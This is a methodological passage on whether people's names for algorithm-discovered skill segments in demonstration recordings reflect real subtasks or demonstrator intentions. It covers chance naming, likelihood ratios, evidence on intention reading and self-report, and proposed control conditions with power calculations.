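Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used factor analysis to look for a small set of abilities behind the test scores of language models. They call these abilities skills, although they are not pieces of behaviour like a robot's skills. They obtained eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tests. To name each factor, they gave language models the tests with the largest loadings on it, asked for a skill name, and then refined the suggestions themselves. They note that "alternative labels are possible" and that the names don't affect the calculations.

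Some of the names are much better supported than others. The factor for general language understanding has nine tests with loadings from 0.78 to 0.86. For "Social / Ethical Judgment", the largest loading is 0.38, for a test about toxic comments, and the next is 0.33, for a broad exam covering dozens of academic subjects. A loading of 0.38 means the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in that test. Armstrong and Soelberg listed only loadings above 0.5, so by their standard this factor would have had no tests to base a name on.

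Maimon and colleagues report that different wordings of the request led to the same interpretations, and they attribute this consistency to the loadings. They may be right, but random factors could easily get consistent names too. A language model repeatedly given "warm, active, enthusiastic, ambitious" will probably keep suggesting something like "social leadership". Repeated naming tests how clearly a list suggests a name, but the list may still have arisen by chance.

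They also tested whether the factors arose by chance. When they left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with only small changes, and leaving out any single test made even less difference. These checks resemble the split-sample testing that Armstrong and Soelberg recommended, and few of the studies of learned skills have checked their results this thoroughly.

They chose the number of factors partly by the rule that Preacher and MacCallum advise against, and they kept the factors uncorrelated. None of their three stress tests used random data. A comparison with random data would have been useful because they had 60 models for 44 tests, which is fewer cases per measurement than the fictional survey's 50 employees for 20 traits. The strongest factors are very unlikely to be noise, but the comparison might have shown whether the weakest ones were worth naming.

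### Random cuts of a real activity

None of the studies of learned skills discussed so far had people name random cuts of demonstrations. Srivastava and colleagues came closest by cutting demonstrations into equal lengths, but their learners practised the pieces and did not name them. These studies therefore provide no baseline for a 90% acceptance rate, and the best available evidence comes from other kinds of arbitrary material.

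| Arbitrary material | What people or models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | Named the factors | Easy for all nine |
| Random numbers in place of words | Described the features | A description for every example |
| Random numbers in place of words | Predicted from the descriptions | About chance |
| Random language model, real text | Predicted from the descriptions | Similar to a trained model, if the models were large |
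| Triangles moving at random | Described what was happening | Least intention of the three kinds of animation |
| Stills from between breakpoints | Tried to understand the activity | Worse than with stills from breakpoints |

Naming is evidently the easiest of these tests to pass. People can name even complete noise, at least when they expect to find something in it. Predictions and intention ratings are more demanding tests, and both fell when the material contained no pattern or purpose.

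However, a segment cut at random from a demonstration still shows real activity, so it is less like noise than like the random language model that was given real text. In the tea recording, the clip from 0:15 to 0:18 shows a hand on a tap and then running water. People would probably name it easily, agree on the name and see a purpose in it, just as they would for a clip chosen by a good algorithm.

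Questions about the edges of a clip are more likely to reveal the difference between meaningful and arbitrary segments. Viewers could judge whether the action is complete, or predict what will happen in the next second. If a clip stops with the kettle half full, viewers should judge the action incomplete, but they may predict the next second well because the tap is still running.

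## How labels chosen afterwards inflate claims about a demonstrator's intentions

Suppose an algorithm groups the segment from 0:15 to 0:18 of the tea recording with four other clips. A researcher watches all five and names the skill "filling the kettle", and raters accept the name. The researcher then reports that the method found the steps people follow when they make tea. A reader may well conclude that the tea-maker had the subgoal of filling the kettle, and that the algorithm found where it began and ended.

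Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. Anyone can check that the clips show water running into a kettle. Checking that the name fits the whole skill also requires clips that nobody outside the team has seen. Calling the filling a subgoal means interpreting the movement, and saying that the subgoal began at 0:15 is a claim about the tea-maker's plans, which the raters could not check. A phrase such as "aligned with human intuition", from *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, could mean any of these things.

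### Names for random groups

Imagine a large collection of clips in which five actions are equally common: reaching, grasping, pouring, wiping and pulling the hand back. A program puts the clips into groups of five at random, and a researcher names a group whenever at least three of its clips show the same action. For any one action, such as pouring, the chance of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

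Two actions can't both fill three or more of the five places, so the chances for the five actions add up to 5 × 0.058 ≈ 0.29. The researcher could therefore name about three in ten groups by majority, even though the clips were grouped at random.

Much of this comes from choosing the label after seeing the clips. If the researcher had written down "pouring" before looking at a group, the name would have fitted only about one group in 17. A researcher who waits to see which action comes up is five times as likely to find a name that fits.

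Researchers can then print only the groups they managed to name. About eight of 28 random groups would have a majority, close to the nine of 28 clusters that Deshmukh and colleagues named. A name that fits most of a large cluster is much harder to get by chance, so the similar counts don't suggest that their clusters were random.

The choice of clips matters even more. Suppose each random group has 20 clips instead of five, and the researcher chooses five of them to print. Some action will appear at least five times unless all five actions appear exactly four times each, which happens in about 0.3% of groups. The researcher can therefore almost always print five clips of the same action.

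A very common action also makes random groups easier to name. The table shows this effect for groups of five as one action becomes more common, assuming the other four actions share the remaining clips equally.

| Clips that show the most common action | Random groups with a majority |
|---|---|
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 85% |

In kitchen recordings, a hand is often moving towards something or carrying it, so one action could realistically dominate the clips. If that action made up 70% of them, nearly every group with a majority action would get the same name. A researcher would presumably get suspicious after seeing "carrying" eight times in a row, but might not if the names were "carrying", "transporting" and "moving the cup".

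Broader names have a similar effect. If the researcher counts reaching and pulling back as "moving an empty hand", and pouring and wiping as "using an object", there are three possible names instead of five, and 69% of random groups have a majority. With only two names, such as "moving an empty hand" and "handling an object", every group has a majority, because five clips can't split evenly between two names.

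Researchers can inflate a claim by counting matches under a broad name and reporting them under a narrow one. For example, three clips in a group may show someone handling an object, and the clearest of the three may show pouring. "Handling an object" fits the majority, but "pouring" makes a better caption. Armstrong and Soelberg did something similar when they named a factor from random numbers "fascism".

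These calculations assume that each clip shows exactly one action and that the clips are grouped completely at random, though no serious method groups them that way. Chance also becomes a much weaker explanation as the number of clips grows. If the researcher watches ten randomly chosen clips and requires at least six to show the same action, only about 3% of random groups qualify when the five actions are equally common. Luck is a poor explanation for a name that fits 45 of 50 randomly drawn clips, but the name could still fit nearly everything in the recordings.

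### From movement to purpose

Even a name that fits every clip may describe only the movement. "The hand moves to the tap" and "she is going to turn on the tap" fit the same three seconds, but only the second includes a purpose. *Intention Seekers* (2015) describes the processes behind judgements of intention as fast and automatic, and says they favour details relevant to intent. A rater may therefore add a purpose without noticing that it goes beyond what the clip shows.

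Ordinary verbs make it easy to overstate what a demonstrator intended. "Filling" describes a kettle that is getting fuller, but it also suggests that somebody wants it full. A rater who answers "yes" to "filling the kettle" may mean only that water is going in, but the rating form doesn't record which meaning the rater had in mind, and the researcher counts the answer as evidence that the demonstrator had a subgoal.

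Even raters who mean that an action was deliberate may not be judging it by its place in a larger plan. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (2015) reports results that do not fit theories in which higher-level goals determine the smaller actions that serve them. On such a theory, how intentional it seems to choose a nice wine should depend on the goal of having a romantic dinner. The paper suggests that people may plan their own actions differently from how others explain them.

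This is a problem for claims about a learned hierarchy, which depend on the link between the small action and the larger goal. Raters could agree that the tea-maker took the kettle lid off deliberately both times without knowing why in either case.

The algorithm's fit to the recordings can't show what the demonstrator intended either. Jiang and colleagues describe equally good ways of cutting the same recordings into segments, and the demonstrator presumably didn't have a separate plan for each.

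### How much an accepted label should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an accepted label on the probability that a segment matches a true subtask:

odds afterwards = odds before × (acceptance rate for true subtasks ÷ acceptance rate for arbitrary segments).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 30% of an algorithm's segments match true subtasks, and that people accept the labels for 85% of those segments and for 78% of arbitrary ones. These numbers are invented, but not absurd. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.09. If people accept a segment's label, the odds that it matches a true subtask rise from 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43 to about 0.47, which raises the probability from 30% to about 32%.

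Now suppose people accept labels for only 20% of arbitrary segments. The likelihood ratio becomes 4.25, and the odds rise to about 1.82, a probability of about 65%. People still accept 85% of the labels for true subtasks, so a researcher who tested only true subtasks would report 85% in both cases.

| Acceptance of labels for arbitrary segments | Probability after a "yes" | Probability after a "no" |
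|---|---|---|
| 78% | 32% | 23% |
| 20% | 65% | 7% |

A "no" is more informative than a "yes" when people accept nearly everything. Even so, 23% is not far below the researcher's initial 30%.

Adding raters doesn't solve the problem, because they all watch the same clip and so their mistakes aren't independent. If they were, about 17 acceptances with a ratio of 1.09 would together provide as much evidence as one with a ratio of 4.25. But if a random cut happens to show a hand on a tap and then running water, the first rater will probably accept "filling the kettle", and so will the next 16.

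Without ratings of arbitrary segments, nobody can say whether 78% or 20% is closer to the truth for robot or kitchen recordings. The starting probability also matters. If someone already thinks it 90% likely that the tea-maker was trying to fill the kettle, an acceptance with a ratio of 1.09 raises that to about 91%. That confidence may be justified, but nearly all of it comes from knowing how people make tea.

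### The case for inferring intentions

If demonstrators plan in roughly the units that viewers notice, a name that most viewers choose independently will often describe something the demonstrator was trying to do. People who watch a tea recording have usually made tea themselves, and they share the demonstrator's kind of body, kitchen and language. Many everyday verbs, such as "open", "fill" and "wash", name results that people commonly want. Su and Swallow's viewers also agreed well above chance on when an actor's goal changed.

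Some psychologists go further and argue that people can see intentions in movement itself. In *The visible face of intention* (2014), Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues reject the assumption that intentions are hidden in the mind and say that intentions become "visible" in the flow of a person's movements.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, offered a precise account of how people might infer goals. An observer assumes that others take fairly efficient routes to what they want, and then works backwards:

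P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

A goal is more probable if it was already likely in that environment and if someone pursuing it would probably have acted as the person did.

To test this, the researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The participants believed that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a model in which goals usually persist but sometimes change, and 0.82 with those of a model with a single fixed goal.

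In another experiment, 16 people watched a longer path and then judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. The model with changing goals reached 0.95, and the one with a fixed goal only 0.57. So people didn't just assume that the dot had wanted its final destination all along. This gives some support to the idea that viewers can tell where one goal changes to another.

These results show that people infer goals in an orderly and sensible way, but not that they infer the right ones. The dots had no goals. The researchers had drawn each path towards a chosen letter, and the 0.97 measures how closely people agreed with a model of a reasonable observer. Participants also chose among three marked goals, whereas someone naming a skill has to think of the possible goals first.

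A path can also fit several kinds of plan. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter as a subgoal of a larger plan to go somewhere else. An algorithm could correctly cut the recording at the turn in either case, but a viewer would still not know whether the first segment was a completed subgoal or part of an abandoned plan.

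### Real people with known goals

To test whether observers judge intentions correctly, researchers need to know what the actors intended. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) used video and motion-capture cameras to record 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. A statistical classifier that used 16 measurements, such as the height of the wrist, identified the intention correctly for 92.3% of the reaches, so the two kinds of reach do differ.

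People who watched the videos found the differences much harder to use. Each video stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and viewers said whether the person was about to drink or pour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, 18 viewers scored 0.608 for 100 representative reaches, those closest to the average for their intention. That score is clearly better than chance but still low.

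Another 17 viewers saw all 256 reaches that the representative ones had come from. They scored 0.531, which was not significantly better than chance, and got 51.9% of their answers right. Cavallo and colleagues then used a model of earlier viewers' answers to choose 100 different reaches that people should find especially easy. New viewers got 67.7% of these right.

The choice of clips made about 16 percentage points of difference, even though all the clips came from the same 17 actors doing the same two things. Researchers who illustrate a skill with segments from the middle of its cluster choose clips much as Cavallo and colleagues chose the representative reaches.

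If viewers are equally accurate for drinking and pouring, an accuracy of 51.9% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.519 ÷ 0.481 ≈ 1.08, almost the same as in the invented example with 78% acceptance. For the specially chosen clips, the ratio is about 2.1.

### How much a short clip leaves out

*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used clips closer to everyday life. Four actors, seen from across a table, reached for a cup either to drink from it or to move it. They wore hats that hid their eyes, so that viewers could not guess the intention from their gaze. The clips lasted about 1.1 seconds on average, and each ended on the last frame before the cup left the table.

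In the first experiment, 30 people did barely better than chance, with a median of 50.8% correct. The researchers then preregistered a larger online experiment. Its 49 usable participants averaged 46.9%, which is strong evidence that they couldn't tell the two intentions apart. The average is low enough to suggest that viewers shared a slightly wrong idea of what reaching for a drink looks like, in which case they could have agreed with one another and still been wrong.

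Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so they can't say whether viewers missed the information or the clips didn't contain it. The test was also harder than most tests of skill names, which usually show more than a reach. Viewers wouldn't have had to guess if the clip had continued until the cup reached the actor's mouth. Still, algorithms that cut where movement changes will often produce a reach as a separate piece, and anyone who named that piece "reaching for a drink" would be claiming more than viewers can tell from the clip.

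Baker and colleagues' mazes show how earlier events can resolve an ambiguity in a short clip. In some mazes, the shortest route to B went through a gap in a wall. After ten steps, the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. When the dot had gone around the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B should have used the gap. If a clip had started after the dot passed the wall, viewers would have had no reason to prefer A.

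The researchers also tested a rule that the dot's goal is whatever lies in the direction of its latest move. Across the first experiment, this rule did almost as well as their best model, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.97. The latest move alone is therefore often enough to guess what other viewers will say. The rule fails mainly where different goals lead to the same movement, as in the two removals of the kettle lid.

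The surroundings also help people infer intentions. *Investigating the ability to read others' intentions using humanoid robots* (2015) describes a person reaching for a drawer with a closed bottle of wine on the table. Most people would guess that the person wants a bottle opener and not a fork. If the clip shows only the hand and the drawer, or if the bottle appears only two seconds before the clip starts, raters have to guess without seeing the bottle.

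Observers also seem to predict an actor's intention better when the actor moves as they do. In *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding*, De Marco, Scalona and colleagues (2020) found this by recording the reaches of 21 volunteers and later asking them to predict an actor's intention from the reach alone. Intentions may be harder to read from a robot arm with joints in unfamiliar places, or from surgical instruments the observer has never used. The argument from shared experience is therefore strongest for people doing ordinary tasks, but many skill-discovery papers use robots and simulated agents.

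### Asking the demonstrator

Researchers can get different evidence by asking the demonstrator. Another rater would see the same clip and could make the same mistake, but the demonstrator may remember things that no camera recorded. The tea-maker, for example, may know whether they took the lid off the second time to pour water out or to check how much was in the kettle.

Such reports have a poor reputation, largely because of *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, as an outsider would,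 rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds.

They also describe a study in which participants read a job application and judged the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, and asked participants how much each had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen an application, guessed what the effects would be. For each of four judgements, the participants' reports correlated with the outsiders' guesses at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about what affected judgements of intelligence, but the participants' reports were close to useless for the other three. Each correlation compares only five averages, so the exact values are unreliable and are weak evidence about any one person.

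Nisbett and Wilson propose that a correct report shows someone is aware of what influenced them only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider with a general description of the situation. By this standard, a tea-maker who says "I filled the kettle, switched it on and got out the cups" has added very little, because a stranger would have written the same list without seeing the recording.

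However, Nisbett and Wilson doubt what people say about the causes of their judgements and behaviour more than what they say about their aims. They accept that people know more about their own plans than observers do, and that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. It is therefore safer to ask "What were you trying to do?" than "Why did you choose that cup?"

Answers to even the safer question become less reliable with time. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as the events recede, because people forget details and fill the gaps with what usually happens. If asked just after making the tea, the tea-maker might remember removing the lid a second time, but leave it out if asked the next day. Raters rely on the same stereotypes, so a late report could match their labels very well without confirming them.

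Someone who has made tea thousands of times may take the lid off out of habit, without deciding to, and still give a good reason when asked. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) suggests that people attribute actions to habit less often than they should, possibly because they notice their own planning more than their own habits, but it leaves this for future research to test. If the suggestion is right, demonstrators and raters will both tend to report subgoals for movements that had no subgoal of their own.

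Self-reports have been more accurate in more recent work. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the same weights from their choices. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

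Morris and colleagues also applied something close to Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing other participants all of a person's choices and paying them for accurate guesses about how the person had chosen. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, so they seem to have known something that the choices didn't reveal. They were less good at saying which mental shortcuts they had used, but still did better than chance.

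This is good evidence that people can report on decisions they have just made. But participants compared two homes feature by feature, making every choice deliberately and knowing which features were on offer, whereas much of making tea, such as filling a kettle, needs no comparison. The study supports asking demonstrators soon after a recording, but it doesn't show how well they could say when one subgoal ended and the next began.

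In much skill-discovery research the demonstrator is a program, so researchers cannot ask it what each segment was for. Unless they have a record of its subgoals, like the fetch list in Jiang and colleagues' grid world, a segment's name can only describe the movement.

### The three-second pieces again

Raters would probably accept the labels "taking the lid off" for the piece of the tea recording from 0:12 to 0:15 and "filling the kettle" for the next one. But the tea-maker was presumably trying to fill the kettle throughout both pieces, so the cut at 0:15 splits one subgoal in two.

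If the clock had started 1.5 seconds later, one piece would have run from 0:13.5 to 0:16.5. It would have shown the lid finishing coming off and the hand reaching the tap, and someone would have named it "getting the kettle ready to fill". Raters might well have accepted that name too. The tea-maker would still have made the tea the same way, with the same subgoals at the same times.

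## Controls that separate learned skills from arbitrary segments

Researchers could easily test whether raters accept names for an algorithm's segments more readily than for three-second pieces of the same recording. Suppose 30 people each make tea and toast twice, and an algorithm cuts the 60 recordings into segments and groups these into 12 skills. The researchers then make control segments from the same recordings and run the same tests on both kinds.

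### Five kinds of control segment

Each control tests a different reason why the learned skills might be easy to name, other than the algorithm having found real subtasks.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random cuts of matched length | Put the lengths of a recording's learned segments in random order and lay them end to end | Any clip of about that length is easy to name |
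| Shifted boundaries | Move every learned cut later by the same amount, such as 1.5 seconds | The cuts only need to be in roughly the right place |
| Fixed-length pieces | Cut every three seconds | A clock does as well as the algorithm |
| Shuffled membership | Keep the learned segments but deal them at random into 12 groups of the original sizes | The segments are easy to name however they are grouped |
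| Untrained model | Run the whole method with random numbers in place of the learned parameters | The result needs no training |

Researchers also need to group the random and fixed-length segments. They can encode these segments with the trained model and cluster them with the original settings, so that only the boundaries differ. If they assigned the segments to groups at random, the control would have both worse boundaries and worse groups, and they couldn't tell which had affected the judgements. Shifted segments can stay in the groups of the segments they came from.

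A few random cuts will land next to learned ones by luck, and they should stay in the control because removing them would make it worse than chance.

Some of these controls have precedents. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared video summaries built around algorithm-selected moments with summaries built around randomly sampled ones. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) used a control close to shuffled membership for images. Its algorithm cuts photographs into patches and groups similar ones, such as car wheels. Thirty people compared four patches from one group with four random patches from photographs of the same kind of thing, and chose the learned group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

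This is good evidence for the grouping but no evidence for the cuts, because the random patches seem to have come from the same cutting procedure. A forced choice can also turn a small difference into a large majority. The participants then described the set they chose in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. But nobody named the sets they rejected, so it is unclear how much people would have agreed on a word for random patches.

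An untrained model can score surprisingly close to a trained one. In one comparison in *SAEBench* (2025), simple classifiers given a language model's internal activations were right 94% of the time with a trained model and 84% with an untrained one. Automatic scores for feature descriptions were only slightly higher for the trained model, though most measures that used known labels clearly separated the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that testing against a model with random weights removes some false discoveries and substantially reduces the effects found in standard analyses.

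Researchers also need to say which parts of the model are random, because the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues also picked out known concepts almost as well as ordinary autoencoders did (0.69 against 0.72). For skills, the simplest choice is to randomise everything that produces the codes and run the grouping step as usual.

### Naming, matching and shuffled names

Three separate groups of people take part:

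1. Namers watch six clips from one learned skill or one control group and write a short name for it.
2. Matchers see one of these names with four new clips, and pick the clip that fits. One clip comes from the group that the name describes and three come from other groups made in the same way.
3. People in the shuffled-names group see the same four clips, but with a name that belongs to a different group.

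Namers should be able to say they see nothing in common. In the naming task of *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), for example, participants wrote "no pattern" when they could not name a set of images. Such answers should stay in the analysis, because dropping them would leave only the control groups that happened to be easy to name. Each should count as a guess, which is right 25% of the time.

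Each matcher gets a name drawn at random from the namers' answers, so the matching test measures how well a typical name works rather than how well the best one does. Drawing at random also means the test doesn't depend on how anyone merges synonyms. To measure name agreement, the researchers still need a merging rule, chosen in advance and applied by someone who doesn't know which names came from controls.

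The matchers see clips from recordings that the namers didn't see. As in an intrusion test, the wrong answers should show the same objects as the right one where possible.

In the shuffled-names group, the right answer is still the clip from the original skill, so people should score about 25%. A higher score means that something other than the name reveals the answer. The four clips must not include one from the skill that the shuffled name came from, because people would choose the clip that fits the name and score below 25%.

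Afterwards, both groups see single clips and say whether the name they were given fits. If people accept 85% of the real names but also 60% of the shuffled ones, much of the 85% comes from names that fit almost any clip or from raters who accept almost any name.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, ran a similar matching test on photographs that two algorithms had grouped. Participants saw ten photographs from a group and chose which of two new ones belonged with them. Others saw a short written description of the group instead. They could answer only one question per group per day, so that they wouldn't learn the group from the questions themselves.

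When the wrong photograph was chosen at random, average scores ranged from 94% to 100%, excluding the groups that fitted existing categories worst. When it came from the most similar group, scores fell to between 55% and 75%, with guessing at 50%. Each result alone would give a very different impression of the groups, so a study of skills should include both random and similar wrong answers and report them separately.

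For one algorithm's least conventional groups, people scored higher with a description (84%) than with ten photographs (72%), partly because a phrase such as "low quality photo" is clearer than ten bad photographs. A skill could likewise have a useful name that viewers would be unlikely to think of themselves.

With 12 skills, the researchers can test every one. If there were 200, they would draw a random sample before watching any clips. They would also draw the clips for each skill at random.

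### What placebo explanations changed

Studies of explanations have long used placebo conditions, and the results suggest that ratings will often not match test results. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pensions. Everyone did ten practice problems and saw the right answers. A third also got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got placebos, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and the rest got no explanations.

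When participants solved ten more problems without help, their average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebo explanations and 2.87 after no explanations. The useful explanations were significantly better than the placebos, which were no better than no explanation. Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent.

Two of the three satisfaction statements asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it, so the satisfaction scores don't quite show that people can't tell a placebo from a useful explanation. Useful explanations scored slightly higher than placebos on statements about whether the explanations had helped, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Still, a researcher who had only the satisfaction scores would have missed a difference that the test found.

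The same team had already tried this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). The placebo explanation "This move is the most advantageous" gave learners no new information, while the useful explanation "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" described a tactic. Again, learners did significantly better on the test after useful explanations.

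Placebos don't always do as well as real explanations in ratings. Shymanski and colleagues review one earlier study in which placebos raised trust in a food recommender as much as real explanations did, and another in which meaningful and meaningless heatmaps produced different levels of confidence. Ratings can also understate how useful an explanation is. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants were not satisfied with the explanations, even though these helped them understand the strategies of game-playing agents.

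A name like "moving the arm" works as a placebo for skills because it fits almost any clip. A shuffled name is different because it may be specific, but it belongs to another skill. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a baseline that shuffles descriptions among a model's features.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, also tested shuffled explanations, using language models as judges. The models saw 60 forecasts of a household's electricity use and said whether the error in each was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the forecast's own explanation and 45.8% with one written for a different forecast. These differences were not significant. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with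 the forecast's own and 3.90 with the shuffled one.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. That may be right, but the increase for shuffled explanations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The task was also poorly suited to telling real explanations from shuffled ones. The error was medium in 29 of the 60 forecasts, so always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the judges were in any condition. The real explanations gave no benefit that shuffling could remove. In a study of skills, the shuffled-names group will likewise be informative only if the real names help people do better than guessing.

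### Subgoals written down beforehand

Before each recording, the demonstrator writes a list of subgoals in their own words, such as "fill the kettle" and "put bread in the toaster". Right after the recording, they watch it and mark when they started each one. They may mark a subgoal as dropped or note one that came up along the way, but the original list stays unchanged.

The marks still depend on memory, so each demonstrator should mark at least one recording twice. In the parking study by Srivastava and colleagues, two of the three experts placed boundaries very differently the second time. If demonstrators' marks shift by two seconds between viewings, it is unreasonable to expect an algorithm to match them within half a second.

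Someone with no other role in the study keeps the lists until the algorithm's output is final and the raters have finished. Otherwise, a researcher might adjust the number of skills until the cuts matched the lists, or a rater might borrow a name from them.

The comparison with the lists also needs a control. Suppose a four-minute recording has 12 changes of subgoal, and a cut counts as correct if it is within one second of a change. The two-second windows around the changes cover 24 of the 240 seconds, so about 10% of random cuts will be correct. Cutting every three seconds would put a cut within one second of about two-thirds of the changes, without using any knowledge of tea-making. An algorithm therefore has to do better than the same number of random cuts, both in how many of its cuts are near a change and in how many changes have a cut nearby.

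The researchers can also use the lists to make segments for the raters, by cutting some recordings where the demonstrators said their subgoals changed. This shows how well the raters' test works on segments known to match subgoals. Suppose people accept names for 75% of random segments, 85% of learned ones and 90% of the demonstrators' own. The learned segments are then two-thirds of the way from the random ones to the demonstrators'. But if people accept names for only 76% of the demonstrators' segments, the test can barely detect subgoals, and a poor result would be weak evidence against the algorithm.

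### How many judgements, raters and clips

The main result is a difference with a 95% confidence interval:

D = acceptance rate for learned segments − acceptance rate for control segments.

The researchers should choose one control for the main comparison in advance, and random cuts of matched length are the natural choice. Suppose they expect acceptance rates of 85% and 75%, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements they need in each condition is

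n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 250.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

Judgements by the same rater aren't independent, though, because some raters are more lenient than others. If each rater makes m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

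With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study then needs about 725 judgements in each condition, or about 37 raters.

Having a few people make many judgements is an inefficient way to reach that number. Lu and Pan collected 1,008 judgements of time divisions from only nine reviewers, about 112 each. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 12.1, and the 1,008 judgements would be worth about 83 independent ones.

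Even with 725 judgements per condition, an observed difference of 10 percentage points has a wide interval, from about 3 to 17 points. A statistically convincing difference can also say little about a single segment. Even if every learned segment matched a true subtask, the likelihood ratio for an accepted label would be only 0.85 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.13.

The calculation assumes that different raters judge the learned and control segments. If each rater judges both, a lenient rater raises both acceptance rates, and the leniency mostly cancels out of the difference. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains this advantage in general terms. However, raters who see both kinds may start to compare them and reject a random segment they would have accepted on its own.

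The clips are also a sample, so other clips of the same skill could give a different result, and adding raters does not reduce that uncertainty. Suppose a study uses 20 learned clips and 20 control clips, and acceptance varies from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even with unlimited raters, the 95% interval would extend about 12 points either side of the observed difference. With 200 clips of each kind, it would extend about 4 points.

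Psychologists often average over the words or faces in an experiment and treat only the participants as a sample. Judd and colleagues warn that this produces too many false positives, and suspect that many failures to replicate come from it. The remedy, which *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) also recommends, is a mixed model. For yes-or-no judgements, a simple version is

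log-odds of "yes" = b₀ + b₁ × L + rater + clip + skill.

L is 1 for a learned segment and 0 for a control, so b₁ measures the difference between them. The other terms account for lenient raters, easy clips and skills with especially fitting names. If raters judge both kinds of segment, the model should let the difference vary from rater to rater. The researchers specify the model before collecting data and then convert b₁ into percentage points.

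### Reading the results

A study can fail to find a difference between learned and random segments without showing that there is none. If both are accepted about 80% of the time, showing that their acceptance rates are within 5 percentage points of each other would take about 1,100 independent judgements per condition, or about 3,200 with the same design effect. A study with 725 would often be inconclusive.

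| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Learned segments do no better than random cuts | The names fit because the recordings show familiar activities |
| They beat random cuts but not shifted boundaries | The algorithm finds roughly the right places, and greater precision adds little |
| They beat random cuts but not fixed-length pieces | The algorithm's choice of where to cut adds little beyond regular spacing |
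| They beat differently cut segments but not shuffled groups | The cuts are good, but the groups are not recognisable skills |
| They do no better than an untrained model | Training added nothing that these tests can detect |
| They beat every control on matching but miss the stated subgoals | The skills are real patterns of movement, and their names help people recognise them, but they are not the demonstrators' subgoals |
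| They match the stated subgoals, but people can't name them | The algorithm found subgoals that the raters don't know or can't see |
| They beat every control and match the stated subgoals | The segments are both recognisable and close to what the demonstrators said they intended |

A hand slowing before contact could easily produce good matching and missed subgoals. That result would still be useful, because a robot needs to slow down before contact whatever its task. But the researchers would have to call the skill "slowing before contact" rather than "getting ready to pour".

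### Costs and objections

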